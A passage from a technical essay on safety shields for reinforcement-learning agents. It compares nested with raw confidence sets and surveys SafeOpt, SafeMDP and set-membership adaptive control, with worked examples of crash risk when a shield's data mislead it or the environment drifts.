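| Gravity | −2.32, 0.0% | 2.95, 1.9% | 8.27, 3.9% | 11.02, 3.5% | 12.92, 8.2% |

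The stall may explain the results in gravity and antlion. With 2,000 episodes between updates, the agent spends eight times as long under the permissive fallback as with 250, so the first shield computed from data has data on far more actions. A shield computed early may limit the agent to what it has seen by then. In gravity, where every step carries a small penalty and the agent can leave early, a reward of −2.32 with no unsafe episodes suggests that the agent gives up on most of the checkpoints. The explanation doesn't fit sinkholes, where the most frequent updates gave the highest rewards.

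In aircraft, the cautious shield also held the agent to an imperfect route that the agent had found early on. Data collected along that route narrowed its intervals, so it looked safer than routes with wide intervals, although an unexplored route might have been safer. Optimistic shields did better here. This form of the stall comes from the fallback, which compares actions with each other and so favours those with more data. The shield relied on the fallback for longest in this environment because the other plane's random movements take more data to learn.

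The horizon also affects how much the shield permits. In gravity, increasing the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent, but it also reduced the final reward from 24.61 to 1.24. Uncertainty adds up over the steps of a long horizon, so the interval for each step must be narrower.

Hoeffding intervals need a lot of data to meet this requirement. Suppose a route passes five places where a crash is possible, and its total risk must be at most 0.05. The upper bound on the crash probability at each place must then be about 0.01. If δ = 0.1, as in these experiments, and is divided among 1,000 transitions, Hoeffding's inequality requires nearly 50,000 visits to each place, even if no crash ever happens. An agent that passes each place once per episode would visit it only 10,000 times in 10,000 episodes, the length of the antlion runs shown on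 the maps. Clopper–Pearson intervals would need about 1,000 visits to each place, so the large data requirement comes largely from the choice of inequality.

The clearest evidence that the stall lowers reward is the comparison with random steps confined to permitted actions. Confining them kept the agent from better routes in antlion and gravity. It made no significant difference in some other environments, because the first route the agent found was good enough.

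These results do not test nesting, because the program never intersects its intervals with earlier ones. Even if it did, its fallback could still withdraw actions. A growing permitted set would not have proved the final policy safe here, since that policy's risk exceeded 5 per cent in nine of the 25 combinations of environment and update interval.

### Data from elsewhere

A forbidden action can still become permitted if the data come from outside the shielded agent's own experience, but someone or something else has to try the action first. In the experiments of Galesloot and colleagues, a baseline policy collected the dataset before any shield existed. It chose actions at random half the time in three of their four benchmarks and 95 per cent of the time in the fourth. Random choices cover many actions, which helps the shield, but in a real system they would be the dangerous part of the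 project.

An agent learning from a fixed dataset also can't collect more data to fill the gaps. In the Frozen Lake benchmark, where the agent crosses a grid with holes, small datasets led to shielded policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The unshielded policies were worse, because they also missed the goal and took unsafe actions. With larger datasets, the shielded policies matched the unshielded ones, so the shield did not prevent good policies once there were enough data.

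In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), the agent explores, the program learns an MDP from the recorded runs and builds a shield from it, and the shielded agent then collects more data for the next round of learning. In slippery gridworlds, the later shields prevented many violations. The agent has no shield during the first runs because the method starts without a model.

A designer who already has a safe policy can run it for the first episodes. *DOPE* (2021) does this because its cautious planning problem may have no solution while the confidence sets are still wide. It runs the known policy for a number of episodes computed in advance, until the data are good enough for the algorithm to take over. This makes the start safe, but a policy that never tries other actions yields data only about the ones it takes.

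A simulator that can start from any state avoids the stall, because the program can sample every action any number of times. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used this approach on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld with coloured bombs, and Pacman, drawing between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state and action. They set the overall confidence to 0.95 and averaged the results over three random seeds. They tested their own shields, with and without a known graph, alongside one computed from the true probabilities and one computed from point estimates.

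With few samples, sometimes no usable shield existed. In the slippery variant of Pacman, the intervals were so wide that no policy could meet the required safety probability in the worst case. As the samples increased, the robust shields became less restrictive, and the reward approached that of the shield with the true probabilities. The shield based on point estimates often gave a high reward early on, but it frequently failed to meet the safety requirement with small and medium samples.

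These experiments are better evidence that the point estimates fail than that the robust shields are safe. Each safety measurement used 15 episodes, and even 45 episodes without a violation, 15 for each seed, would be compatible with a true risk of up to 6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The proof is stronger evidence than the experiments that the robust shields are safe.

The results show that permissions grow when samples are spread evenly across state-action pairs. But in a model with 400 states and four actions, taking 20,000 samples of each pair would require 32 million simulated steps. The intervals describe the simulator, and they apply to the real system only if the two have the same transition probabilities. Each shield was complete before the agent began to learn, so no update could withdraw a permitted action, and this study doesn't test nesting either.

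### Evidence from permitted actions

When the permitted set stops growing, the remaining option is to learn about a forbidden action from similar permitted ones. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, illustrate this with a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground. Position on the rope changes the same way at both heights, so practice on the low rope yields transition probabilities for the high one.

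To bound the risk of an untried action using data from a similar one, the algorithm needs a function that says which outcomes of the two actions correspond, and an upper limit, Δ, on the difference between their probabilities, summed over all outcomes. If the outcomes match one to one, the probability of any single outcome differs by at most Δ/2. Suppose a permitted action crashes with probability at most 0.05, and a similar untried action has Δ = 0.06. The untried action then crashes with probability at most 0.08, so a shield with θ = 0.10 can permit it at once. As before, the program intersects the bounds by keeping the smaller of this one and the untried action's own. But if the designer has overestimated the similarity, the bound may be false, and trying the permitted action more often won't reveal the error.

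Roderick and colleagues require much closer similarity than this example, because they want the agent never to take a dangerous action, however long it runs. To extend the safe set to a new action, the agent must know a way back, and every step on that way must have a counterpart in the safe set with Δ at most a quarter of the smallest transition probability. If that probability is 0.01, Δ can be at most 0.0025, so an action and its counterpart must be nearly identical. They defend the assumption by arguing that without it the agent might at some point be unable to extend the safe set and be stuck with a poor policy forever. A threshold shield could accept looser analogies, since it tolerates some risk.

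The tests used a gridworld of five islands surrounded by danger and a platform game. Neither the algorithm nor the other explorers confined to the safe set ever entered an unsafe state. Three explorers without that restriction entered 85, 915 and 5,016 unsafe states on average in the gridworld, and 83, 768 and 542 in the platform game. The one with the lowest averages explores only where it expects a good route, so even well-directed exploration did not avoid unsafe states. All the explorers could use the analogies, which held by design in both environments. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how often a designer of a real system could supply them.

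In continuous systems, a smoothness assumption can replace the analogy. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (Reed and Lahijanian, 2024) builds an interval MDP for a system with continuous states, using data that also train the system's neural-network controller. It assumes a known limit on how irregular the dynamics can be, so a sample at one point can narrow the intervals around it. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) combines a similar assumption with intersected intervals. If the safety measure changes by at most L per unit of distance, a new state counts as safe when a known state's lower bound, minus L times the distance between them, still meets the requirement. The lower bounds never fall because the intervals are intersected, so a state that has passed this test continues to pass it.

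This kind of growth extends outward from what is already permitted. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) adds a state only if the agent can both reach it safely and return safely to the existing safe set. A safe region on the far side of a dangerous one may therefore remain forbidden however much data the agent collects. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) acknowledges that an agent can't discover safe policies disconnected from the known ones without running policies that may be unsafe.

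### Comparing nested and raw sets

No published experiment appears to compare nested with raw sets in shielding. A comparison could reasonably start from the code of Brorholt and colleagues, which is available online. The nested and raw versions should both use intervals with simultaneous coverage, such as those from the Beta test, so that they differ only in the intersection. A fixed backup action should replace the fallback, which can withdraw permissions for other reasons. A third version could use raw sets with a rule against revoking permissions, to test whether intersecting the sets has any benefit beyond preventing revocation.

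Agents under different shields would soon take different actions and collect different data, so it would help to start with recorded runs. For each recording, the program computes the sequence of shields under every version and counts the permissions granted and withdrawn. Because every version uses the same recordings, any difference comes from the method. A benchmark's true probabilities are known, so the program can also check whether the intersection still contains them and count the permissions that a shield with full knowledge would refuse.

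Experimenters would then have to train agents under each version and measure reward, violations and the drop after each update. A hundred repetitions may be too few, because if withdrawals affect 3 per cent of runs, there is about a one in twenty chance that none of the hundred runs contains any.

When a program pools its data, old intervals rarely tighten the current one by much, so the permitted sets with and without nesting will probably be similar most of the time. The experiment should therefore include frequent updates and many actions close to the threshold. It should also vary how often the agent takes random steps outside the shield. Nesting should help most when the agent never takes such steps, because without nesting it then can't regain an action that it lost to an unlucky batch of data.

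## Nested sets in safe exploration and adaptive control

Nested sets may be untested in shielding, but two related fields have used them for years. In safe Bayesian optimisation, a program searches for good settings of a system, such as the gains of a robot's controller, without ever trying a harmful one. In robust adaptive control, a controller steers a machine while still estimating how the machine responds. Methods in both fields intersect each new set with the earlier ones for much the same reason as a shield would, which is that new data should not undo a decision the system already relies on.

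### SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches a finite set of settings for the one that maximizes an unknown function f. Every setting x it tries must satisfy f(x) ≥ h. In one application, f is the muscle activity that an electrode configuration triggers in an injured spinal cord, and bad configurations are often painful. The search starts from a seed set S₀ of settings known to be safe, and each trial returns f(x) plus noise.

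A Gaussian process converts these measurements into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every setting, including those the program hasn't tried. It can do this because a function called the kernel specifies how closely the values at any two settings are related. The raw interval at round t is

Qₜ(x) = [μₜ₋₁(x) − √βₜ · σₜ₋₁(x), μₜ₋₁(x) + √βₜ · σₜ₋₁(x)],

where βₜ controls the width. SafeOpt intersects it with everything that came before:

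Cₜ(x) = Cₜ₋₁(x) ∩ Qₜ(x).

C₀(x) is [h, ∞) for settings in the seed set and the whole real line for all others. Let ℓₜ(x) be the lower end of Cₜ(x), which can only rise. SafeOpt also uses the smoothness test from the previous section, with a known limit L (a Lipschitz constant) on how much f can change per unit of distance. The safe set Sₜ contains every setting x′ for which some x in Sₜ₋₁ satisfies

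ℓₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two settings.

For example, if h = 0.2 and L = 0.1, a setting with the interval [0.6, 1.0] certifies everything within 4 units, because the value can fall by at most 0.4 over that distance. If the next raw interval is [0.5, 0.9], that interval alone would certify only settings within 3 units. The running intersection is [0.6, 0.9], so everything within 4 units remains certified.

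Sui and colleagues say only that they intersect the intervals "for technical reasons". Their convergence argument relies on the width of Cₜ(x) never increasing. A year later, other researchers adapted the algorithm to MDPs and explicitly gave preserving the safe set as a purpose of the intersection.

### Safe exploration in a finite MDP

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents the SafeMDP algorithm, which differs from a shield in what the agent has to learn. The agent knows the transitions, which are deterministic, but not the safety feature r(s), a number attached to each state that must be at least h in every state the agent visits. The paper's example is a rover on Mars that knows which way it will move but not how steep the ground is.

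SafeMDP uses the same intersection as SafeOpt and maintains two sets. Sₜ contains the states whose safety feature is high enough, as inferred from nearby states. Ŝₜ contains the states in Sₜ that the agent can reach in one step from Ŝₜ₋₁ and from which it can return to Ŝₜ₋₁ through Sₜ. Ŝₜ keeps the rover out of a crater with a safe floor and walls too steep to climb.

A lemma shows by induction that neither set shrinks (Sₜ ⊆ Sₜ₊₁ and Ŝₜ ⊆ Ŝₜ₊₁). A state s is in Sₜ because some state s′ in Ŝₜ₋₁ certified it. By the induction hypothesis, s′ is also in Ŝₜ, and its lower bound can't have fallen, so it still certifies s. Any path into s or back from it is still available because the sets it runs through haven't shrunk. As with a threshold shield, the proof doesn't use the true values, so neither set shrinks even if the intervals are wrong.

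Expansion takes more than nesting. SafeMDP identifies *expanders*, safe states that would certify at least one new state if their true value were as high as their upper bound. It always measures the expander with the widest interval. If the safe set doesn't change, the widths of all the expanders fall to some chosen accuracy ε within a bounded number of measurements. Now suppose that a safe state s′ satisfies

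r(s′) − ε − L · d(s′, s) ≥ h

for some state s outside the set. Once the interval at s′ has a width of at most ε, its lower bound is at least r(s′) − ε, which is enough to certify s. With h = 0.2 and L = 0.1, certifying a state 5 units away takes a lower bound of 0.7. If the true value at s′ is 0.75 and ε is 0.05, the algorithm gets there. If the true value is 0.69, no amount of data from s′ will do, as long as the intervals are correct.

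Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits an unsafe state and in finite time finds every state it can safely reach at accuracy ε. The guarantee requires intervals with simultaneous coverage, a valid L, a safe way into each new state and back, and an agent that measures expanders even when they offer no reward. In the synthetic tests of Sui and colleagues, a simpler rule that always tried the most promising safe setting sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it ignored low-value settings at the edge of the safe set. A reward-seeking agent under a shield stalls in the same way.

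In the Mars experiment, the rover explored a 120 by 70 metre area of real terrain data for 525 iterations. SafeMDP covered more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. Without expanders, exploration was also safe but covered only a small part of the area. This experiment doesn't test nesting either, because the program determined the safe set from the raw intervals Qₜ. It also fixed βₜ at 2, which Turchetta and colleagues say aims at safety in each iteration, not over all iterations together, so coverage was at best pointwise. The theorem therefore covers a different algorithm, with nested sets and simultaneous coverage.

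Both versions have stayed in use. The survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) calls them "naive" and "intersectional" confidence intervals. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) still intersects its intervals and derives raw intervals for more general measurement noise.

### Parameter sets in adaptive control

Model predictive control (MPC) plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, measures the new state and plans again. A robust version accepts a plan only if it satisfies the constraints under every model still considered possible. But after the controller takes a step and updates the model, there may be no acceptable plan from the new state. *Recursive feasibility* is the guarantee that this won't happen.

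Lorenzen, Cannon and Allgöwer (2019), in *Robust MPC with recursive model update*, consider a linear system

xₖ₊₁ = A(θ)xₖ + B(θ)uₖ + wₖ,

where x is the state, u is the control input and θ is an unknown but constant vector of parameters. The disturbance w can take any value in a known bounded set W. After each step, the controller computes Δₖ, the set of parameters that could explain the latest measurement with a disturbance inside W, and updates

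Θₖ = Θₖ₋₁ ∩ Δₖ.

If the bound on the disturbance is right, the true parameter is never excluded. This approach, called set-membership identification, goes back to the 1960s.

Suppose full braking reduces a car's speed by θ metres per second in each step, give or take a disturbance of at most 0.1. In an early test the speed falls by 1.05, so θ lies in [0.95, 1.15], and every later step of full braking will reduce the speed by at least 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. The car then approaches a wall at 2.5 metres per second with three steps left. The plan is to brake fully in all three, which removes at least 2.55. In the first step the speed falls by only 0.90, to 1.60. This measurement alone puts θ in [0.80, 1.00], which guarantees a reduction of 0.70 per step, or 1.40 over the two remaining steps. A controller that relied only on the latest set could no longer guarantee a stop. The intersection of the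 two sets is [0.95, 1.00], which still guarantees a reduction of 1.70, enough to stop the car.

The general proof works the same way. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) shows that if the planning problem has a solution at the start and Θₜ ⊆ Θₜ₋₁ at every update, it has a solution at all later times. The new plan is the old plan without the step just carried out, plus a final step in which a fixed feedback law takes over. The old plan allowed for every state the system could be in now. Its remaining constraints held for every parameter in Θₜ₋₁, so they hold for every parameter in Θₜ. The old plan also had to end in a region where the feedback law is safe for all of these parameters, so the added step is safe too.

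With several parameters, Θₖ is a polytope, a region with flat faces, and each measurement can add faces. Lorenzen and colleagues therefore offer a version in which the designer fixes the directions of the faces in advance and updates can only move the faces inwards. This set is somewhat larger than the exact intersection, but it still contains the true parameter and lies inside its predecessor.

Nesting isn't always sufficient, because many controllers for nonlinear systems also plan around a single best estimate of θ, which can move at an update even when the set only shrinks. *A robust adaptive model predictive control framework for nonlinear uncertain systems* (2019) needs an extra term in its feasibility proof to account for this movement. *Robust adaptive MPC using control contraction metrics* (2022) reports that most such schemes need additional restrictions, such as limiting the parameter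 set to balls or hypercubes, and presents a method that avoids them. A shield built on point estimates could similarly withdraw a permitted action when the estimate moves.

The parameters also have to stay constant. In *Adaptive model predictive control for linear time varying MIMO systems*, Tanaskovic, Fagiano and Gligorovski (2019) acknowledge that their earlier set-membership method doesn't provide the same guarantees when the dynamics change over time.

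### What carries over to shields

The argument for keeping old decisions valid applies to shields almost unchanged. A plan, a certified setting and a permitted action all rest on a condition that holds for every model in a set, so the condition still holds when the set shrinks. The brake example also corresponds to an agent whose shield changes during a run.

The expansion results in SafeOpt and SafeMDP don't carry over to an MDP with unrelated transition probabilities. In SafeOpt, a trial at one setting narrows the intervals of its neighbours, and the Lipschitz constant allows the safe set to be extended to untried settings. With unrelated probabilities, trying one action gives no information about an untried one, so the safe set can't expand to untried actions unless the designer links the actions, for example by analogy.

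The measurements are also less informative. A Mars rover can measure the slope while still on safe ground and detect that it is getting steeper. An agent that records only whether it crashed gets no warning, because missing a wall by a centimetre counts the same as missing it by a metre. If a sensor can record the distance to the wall, modelling that distance as a smooth function may work better than counting crashes.

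A shield that learns from counts always needs a confidence level, so it can't offer the certainty of set-membership control. *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation* (2022) notes that its set-membership estimator has a risk tolerance of δ = 0 and guarantees safety with probability 1. One measurement can permanently rule out a parameter because the disturbance can't exceed its bound. Counts never rule out a crash probability in this way. If the true probability is 0.10, 400 visits without a crash are still possible, with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹.

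The hard bound's reliability depends on how well the engineer knows the noise. If the disturbance in the brake example followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, it would exceed 0.1 in magnitude in about 4.6 per cent of steps. Each time, the update would exclude the true θ. The probability of this happening at least once in 100 steps is about 99 per cent.

Intersection also serves a different purpose in the two fields. In adaptive control, each Δₖ uses a single measurement, so in the brake example every new interval is 0.2 wide however long the car has been driving, and all the learning comes from intersecting these intervals. SafeOpt's raw intervals already use all the data, as do those of a shield that pools its counts, so intersection mainly prevents reversals. Good results in adaptive control are therefore not evidence that intersection would narrow a shield's sets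 by much.

### Constants that nobody knows

SafeOpt's guarantees depend on a suitable βₜ. The original formula is βₜ = 2B + 300 · γₜ · ln³(t/δ). Here γₜ measures how much t observations can reveal about f, and B bounds the squared norm of f in the kernel's function space (its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS). Roughly, the norm is large if f varies in ways that are unusual under the kernel. With δ = 0.01 and γₜ = 1, the interval in the first round extends at least 171 standard deviations on either side of the mean, which is so wide that hardly any exploration is possible.

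Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation they know of replaces the formula with a heuristic, often a constant of 2, 3 or 4 standard deviations. This voids the theoretical guarantee. To test whether this matters in practice, they generated 100 functions with an RKHS norm of 10 and drew 10,000 random data sets from each. With 2 standard deviations, the function left its confidence band somewhere in 27 per cent of the data sets on average, though this rate varied widely between functions.

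They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with norm 10. The first row of the table uses the constant 2. The next three use a modern formula for the width, which is much tighter than the original and takes an assumed norm as input. The last row is LoSBO, their alternative to SafeOpt. Performance measures how much of the gap between h and the maximum of f the algorithm closed.

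| Basis for safety | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant of 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Assumed norm 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Assumed norm 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Assumed norm 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

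The worst function matters most here, because the guarantee is supposed to hold with δ = 0.01 for whichever function the user faces. An average failure rate below 1 per cent doesn't help someone whose function has a rate of 13 per cent. SafeOpt is safe with the correct norm, but Fiedler and colleagues find no way to derive a norm bound from what an engineer would normally know. Guessing high isn't a good solution either, since with a bound of twice the true norm, two runs in three didn't explore at all. The experiments don't show how much of the harm comes from intersecting the confidence intervals, because every run used a version of SafeOpt that intersects them.

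LoSBO determines which settings are safe without using the norm. If a trial at x returns y and the noise never exceeds E, then f(x) is at least y − E, so every x′ with y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h is safe. The safe set contains every setting certified by at least one trial so far. This applies set-membership reasoning to SafeOpt, and the guarantee is again certain instead of probabilistic. LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose which safe setting to try next.

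LoSBO still needs L and E. In the experiments, L came from the true function with a 10 per cent margin, and E was twice the true noise bound, so we can't infer from the zero in the table what happens when a user guesses them wrongly. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can judge a maximum slope or a noise level far better than an RKHS norm. That seems right for many physical systems, but a user can still misjudge either one. They also concede that they haven't proved that LoSBO explores sufficiently.

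Other papers keep the norm and try to estimate it. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it from the data, assuming only that the function belongs to the kernel's function space. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately over-estimates the norm and proves a safety guarantee for the whole algorithm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that no SafeOpt-type algorithm can ensure safety in practice while it relies on a numerical bound on the norm. Applications still set the width by hand. For example, *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which tunes communication networks, treats β as a hyperparameter.

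Estimating the norm during the search would also complicate nesting. If a later estimate is higher, the earlier intervals may have been too narrow, and intersecting with them preserves the error. The program would first have to recompute the old intervals with the new norm, which could shrink the safe set.

A shield that estimates each transition probability separately avoids most of this criticism. The Beta test, for example, is valid for any crash probability and needs no norm, slope or noise level, though the designer must still specify the states and their possible successors correctly. A designer who adds a smoothness assumption to get past the stall also depends on a constant like L. If the true L in the earlier example is 0.15 instead of 0.1, a setting 4 units from one with a lower bound of 0.6 may have a value of 0, below the threshold of 0.2. SafeOpt would keep that setting in the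 safe set even after measuring it, because the lower bound that certified it never falls. SafeOpt would stop choosing the setting once its upper bound was below h, but a shield leaves the choice to the agent, which may go back for the reward.

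## When the intersection excludes the true dynamics

A running intersection keeps every bound the program has computed, so a single wrong bound stays in force. Nesting does not make the first error more likely, because the raw sets first exclude the true dynamics at the same step. After that error, the intersection continues to exclude the true dynamics even if later raw sets contain them.

### The first error

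Let C₁, C₂, … be the raw sets, Dᵢ the running intersection of C₁ to Cᵢ, and T the true probabilities. Suppose C₅ is the first raw set that excludes T. Then D₄ contains T, because C₁ to C₄ all do, and D₅ excludes T, because C₅ does. Both sequences therefore first exclude T at the fifth update. The same argument works for any other update, and if no raw set ever excludes T, the running intersection doesn't either. The running intersection therefore keeps the confidence level of the raw sets, as *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) also proves for sets built from bets.

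The argument compares a nested shield with a raw shield built from the same raw sets. But during training, the nested shield may permit an action that the raw one has withdrawn, and the two agents then collect different data. Intervals that are valid at every visit count remain valid when this happens, but with pointwise intervals, each extra visit adds another chance of error.

After a raw set excludes the true dynamics, later raw sets can include them again, but the intersection can't. In the Beta test, for example, the gambler's wealth against the true crash probability tends to zero with probability one, so even if the raw sets exclude the true value at some point, they eventually include it permanently.

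Suilen and colleagues observed this kind of recovery in a task where an agent moves along a chain of 30 states and any step may send it back to the start. At around the fifth trajectory, the agents with Hoeffding intervals and with linearly updating intervals began to choose wrong actions, probably because of a bad estimate further along the chain. They needed about 100 trajectories to find the best policy. An agent with the intervals of UCRL2, an older learning algorithm, went wrong at around 1,000 trajectories and recovered only after 100,000. None of these methods intersects its intervals. The evidence is indirect, since a policy can be poor even when every interval contains the true value, but it shows that a program that recomputes its sets can correct a bad start.

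### Which way the set is wrong

The effect on the shield depends on which models the intersection has removed. If it has removed the riskier ones, the shield's worst case understates the risk. For example, the action in the earlier worked update leads to a secure state, an exposed state of value 0.9 or a crash. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.71, 0.20 and 0.09. The raw intervals of the first update contain all three. At the second update, the interval for the secure state is [0.72, 0.80], which misses the true value by 0.01, while the other two intervals contain theirs.

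The action's true safety value is 0.71 + 0.18 = 0.89, so a shield with θ = 0.10 should forbid it. The second raw set gives 0.891, so the raw shield does forbid it, but the intersection gives 0.900, so the nested shield permits it. Both sets exclude T at this update, but the intersection also keeps the first update's tighter bound on the exposed state, and together the two bounds limit the crash probability to 0.08. Nesting can therefore lead to a wrong permission earlier, even though it does not make the sets exclude T any earlier. The nested shield never withdraws that permission, and the inflated value may also make it wrongly permit actions in states that lead to this one.

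If the set no longer contains the safer models, the shield may stay too strict. Suppose an action has a true crash probability of 0.09, which θ = 0.10 allows, and crashes 17 times in its first 100 visits. This happens about once in 130 cases. The Clopper–Pearson interval is then [0.102, 0.258]. A nested shield can never permit this action, because the upper bound would have to fall to 0.10, and the intersection becomes empty once the upper bound drops below the stored lower bound of 0.102. If the stored lower bound were 0.095, which is still above the true probability, the shield could still permit the action, because the upper bound could settle between 0.095 and 0.10.

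Excluding the true dynamics often doesn't change which actions the shield permits. If the stored upper bound on an action's crash probability is 0.088 and the true probability is 0.09, the shield is still right to permit the action as long as 0.09 is within the safety limit. Errors in how an action's probability is divided between two successors with the same safety value also make no difference. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use this by learning only the transition probabilities relevant to the safety specification.

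### Causes of exclusion

The error probability δ covers only exclusions caused by bad luck. If the raw sets have simultaneous coverage with δ = 0.05, they may exclude T somewhere in the model in up to one training run in twenty. A company that trains a hundred robots separately could see about five such runs.

Large errors of this kind are rare. After 800 visits, the shield would permit an action with a true crash probability of 0.13 only if the estimate were at most 0.052. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of that is at most about 1 in 17,000. So when bad luck causes the shield to wrongly permit an action, the action's risk is usually only slightly above the tolerance.

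Intervals with only pointwise coverage can also exclude the true dynamics by chance, but δ doesn't limit the probability of this over a whole run. Kueffner and colleagues describe a program that stops sampling once its interval looks good enough. A running intersection makes a similar selection without stopping, because it keeps the lowest upper bound so far, which comes from the update where the data looked most favourable. A designer can remove this cause of failure by using a confidence sequence.

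Under drift, when the transition probabilities themselves change, a set that was correct yesterday can exclude today's probabilities even though no data were misleading. No choice of interval prevents this. Brorholt and colleagues assume a static environment for their adaptive shield. They mention other shields that follow a changing environment but need access to the equations that govern it. Suilen and colleagues tested sudden changes by swapping the transition probabilities in their chain after between 100 and 100,000 trajectories. They left Hoeffding's intervals out of this test because such guarantees "lose all meaning" when the distribution changes. Their own method adapted faster when they capped the number of earlier visits an interval could represent, so that old data couldn't outweigh the new.

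A state description can also omit a relevant condition, so the model counts visits with different risks together. Suppose an action crashes with probability 0.01 on a dry road and 0.16 on a wet one, the model doesn't record the weather, and the road is dry on 80 per cent of visits. The average crash probability is 0.04, so the shield will probably permit the action after 800 visits, with an upper bound of about 0.088. That bound is correct for the average, but it excludes the wet-road risk. As long as the mix of weather stays the same, new data will resemble the old, and neither a raw nor a nested shield will correct the mistake.

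Long spells of the same weather make the omission worse for a nested shield. After 5,000 visits in a single dry spell, the expected upper bound is 0.029, below even the long-run average. When the rain returns, the raw bound rises again, but the nested bound does not.

Lowering δ doesn't help against drift or a missing variable. Suppose a designer believes there is a 10 per cent chance that the environment will change during training. With δ = 0.05, the chance that either sampling error or such a change excludes the true dynamics is up to 15 per cent. Reducing δ to 0.001 takes about twice as many visits for the same Hoeffding radius, and the combined chance is still up to 10.1 per cent.

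### A crash probability that rises

To see the effect of drift in the crash example, suppose the crash probability is 0.04 for the first 800 visits and then rises to 0.15, perhaps because a brake has worn out. Both shields use the same pointwise Hoeffding intervals with δ = 0.05 and θ = 0.10, and pool all the data. The program updates after every visit, and the agent takes the action whenever the shield permits it. With crash counts set to their expected values, there are 32 crashes in the first 800 visits, and both shields then have an upper bound of 0.088. This is below 0.15, so both confidence sets exclude the true probability as soon as it changes.

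After k more visits, the raw upper bound is

(32 + 0.15k)/(800 + k) + 1.358/√(800 + k).

The raw upper bound first exceeds 0.10 at k = 132, where the estimate is 0.0556 and the radius is 0.0445. The raw shield then withdraws the action, after about 20 crashes since the change. The nested upper bound stays at 0.088, so the nested shield permits the action until the intersection becomes empty. This happens when the raw lower bound, the estimate minus the radius, exceeds 0.088. At k = 1,720 the estimate is 0.1151 and the radius is 0.0271, so the lower bound is just above 0.0880. By then the agent has crashed about 258 times since the change, so nesting has caused about 238 extra crashes if the agent could have used a safe alternative instead.

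These are expected counts, and individual runs would vary widely around them. A penalty for crashing might also lead the agent to avoid the action sooner.

The raw shield is right to withdraw the action, and it does so long before its set is correct because the bound only has to cross 0.10. For data like these, a pooled interval estimates the average probability over all visits so far, as the more general confidence sequences of Howard and colleagues do explicitly. That average is about 0.056 at withdrawal. If the agent kept taking the action, the raw interval would not contain 0.15 until about 3,400 visits.

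The outcome depends on the size of the change and how much data preceded it. The table lists visits and crashes from the change until the raw shield withdraws the action or the intersection becomes empty, with visits rounded to the nearest ten.

| Visits before the change | New crash probability | Visits until raw shield withdraws | Visits until intersection is empty | Crashes, raw | Crashes, nested |
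|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.12 | 230 | 4,210 | 27 | 505 |
| 800 | 0.15 | 130 | 1,720 | 20 | 258 |
| 800 | 0.50 | 20 | 200 | 12 | 99 |
| 3,200 | 0.15 | 1,900 | 2,040 | 285 | 305 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 8,320 | 3,020 | 1,248 | 452 |

Under nesting, a moderate rise in risk causes more crashes than a large one, because the new data take longer to contradict the old bound. A rise to 0.12 causes about five times as many crashes as a rise to 0.50.

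In the last row, unlike the others, the nested shield reacts first. After 10,000 visits, the old data hold the average down so much that the raw shield takes another 8,320 visits to react. The nested bound has narrowed to 0.054, and the new data contradict it after 3,020 visits. The nested shield is therefore safer here if the program withdraws the action when the intersection is empty. A program with a raw shield could gain the same advantage by checking its intervals for contradictions without using the intersection to grant permissions.

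Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, analyse this check as a way to detect changes. Their condition for a contradiction multiplies the size of the change by the share of the data collected since, and compares the product with the combined widths of the old and new sets. In the example with 800 earlier visits, the product is 0.11 × 1,720/2,520 = 0.075, which matches the sum of the two radii, 0.048 and 0.027. Their theorem uses full widths instead of radii because it has to hold with high probability, not just for expected counts. They show that the delay grows with the amount of earlier data, and consider the check too conservative by itself.

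Much of the delay comes from pooling visits from before and after the change. An interval computed only from visits after the change would contradict the bound of 0.088 after about 480 visits, but the time of the change is unknown. A second paper by Shekhar and Ramdas, *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023), therefore starts a new confidence sequence at every observation and reports a change when the intersection of all the sequences is empty. This causes more false alarms. If nothing changes, the average time to a false alarm is guaranteed to be at least 1/α observations, where α is the error probability of each sequence. For α = 0.05 that is only 20 observations, so a practical detector needs a much smaller α and hence wider intervals.

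### Errors that leave no trace

While the intersection is non-empty, the program cannot directly detect that T is missing from it. The emptiness check compares the raw sets with each other, and they can all overlap in a region that excludes T. The shield also still passes the test of never withdrawing a permission.

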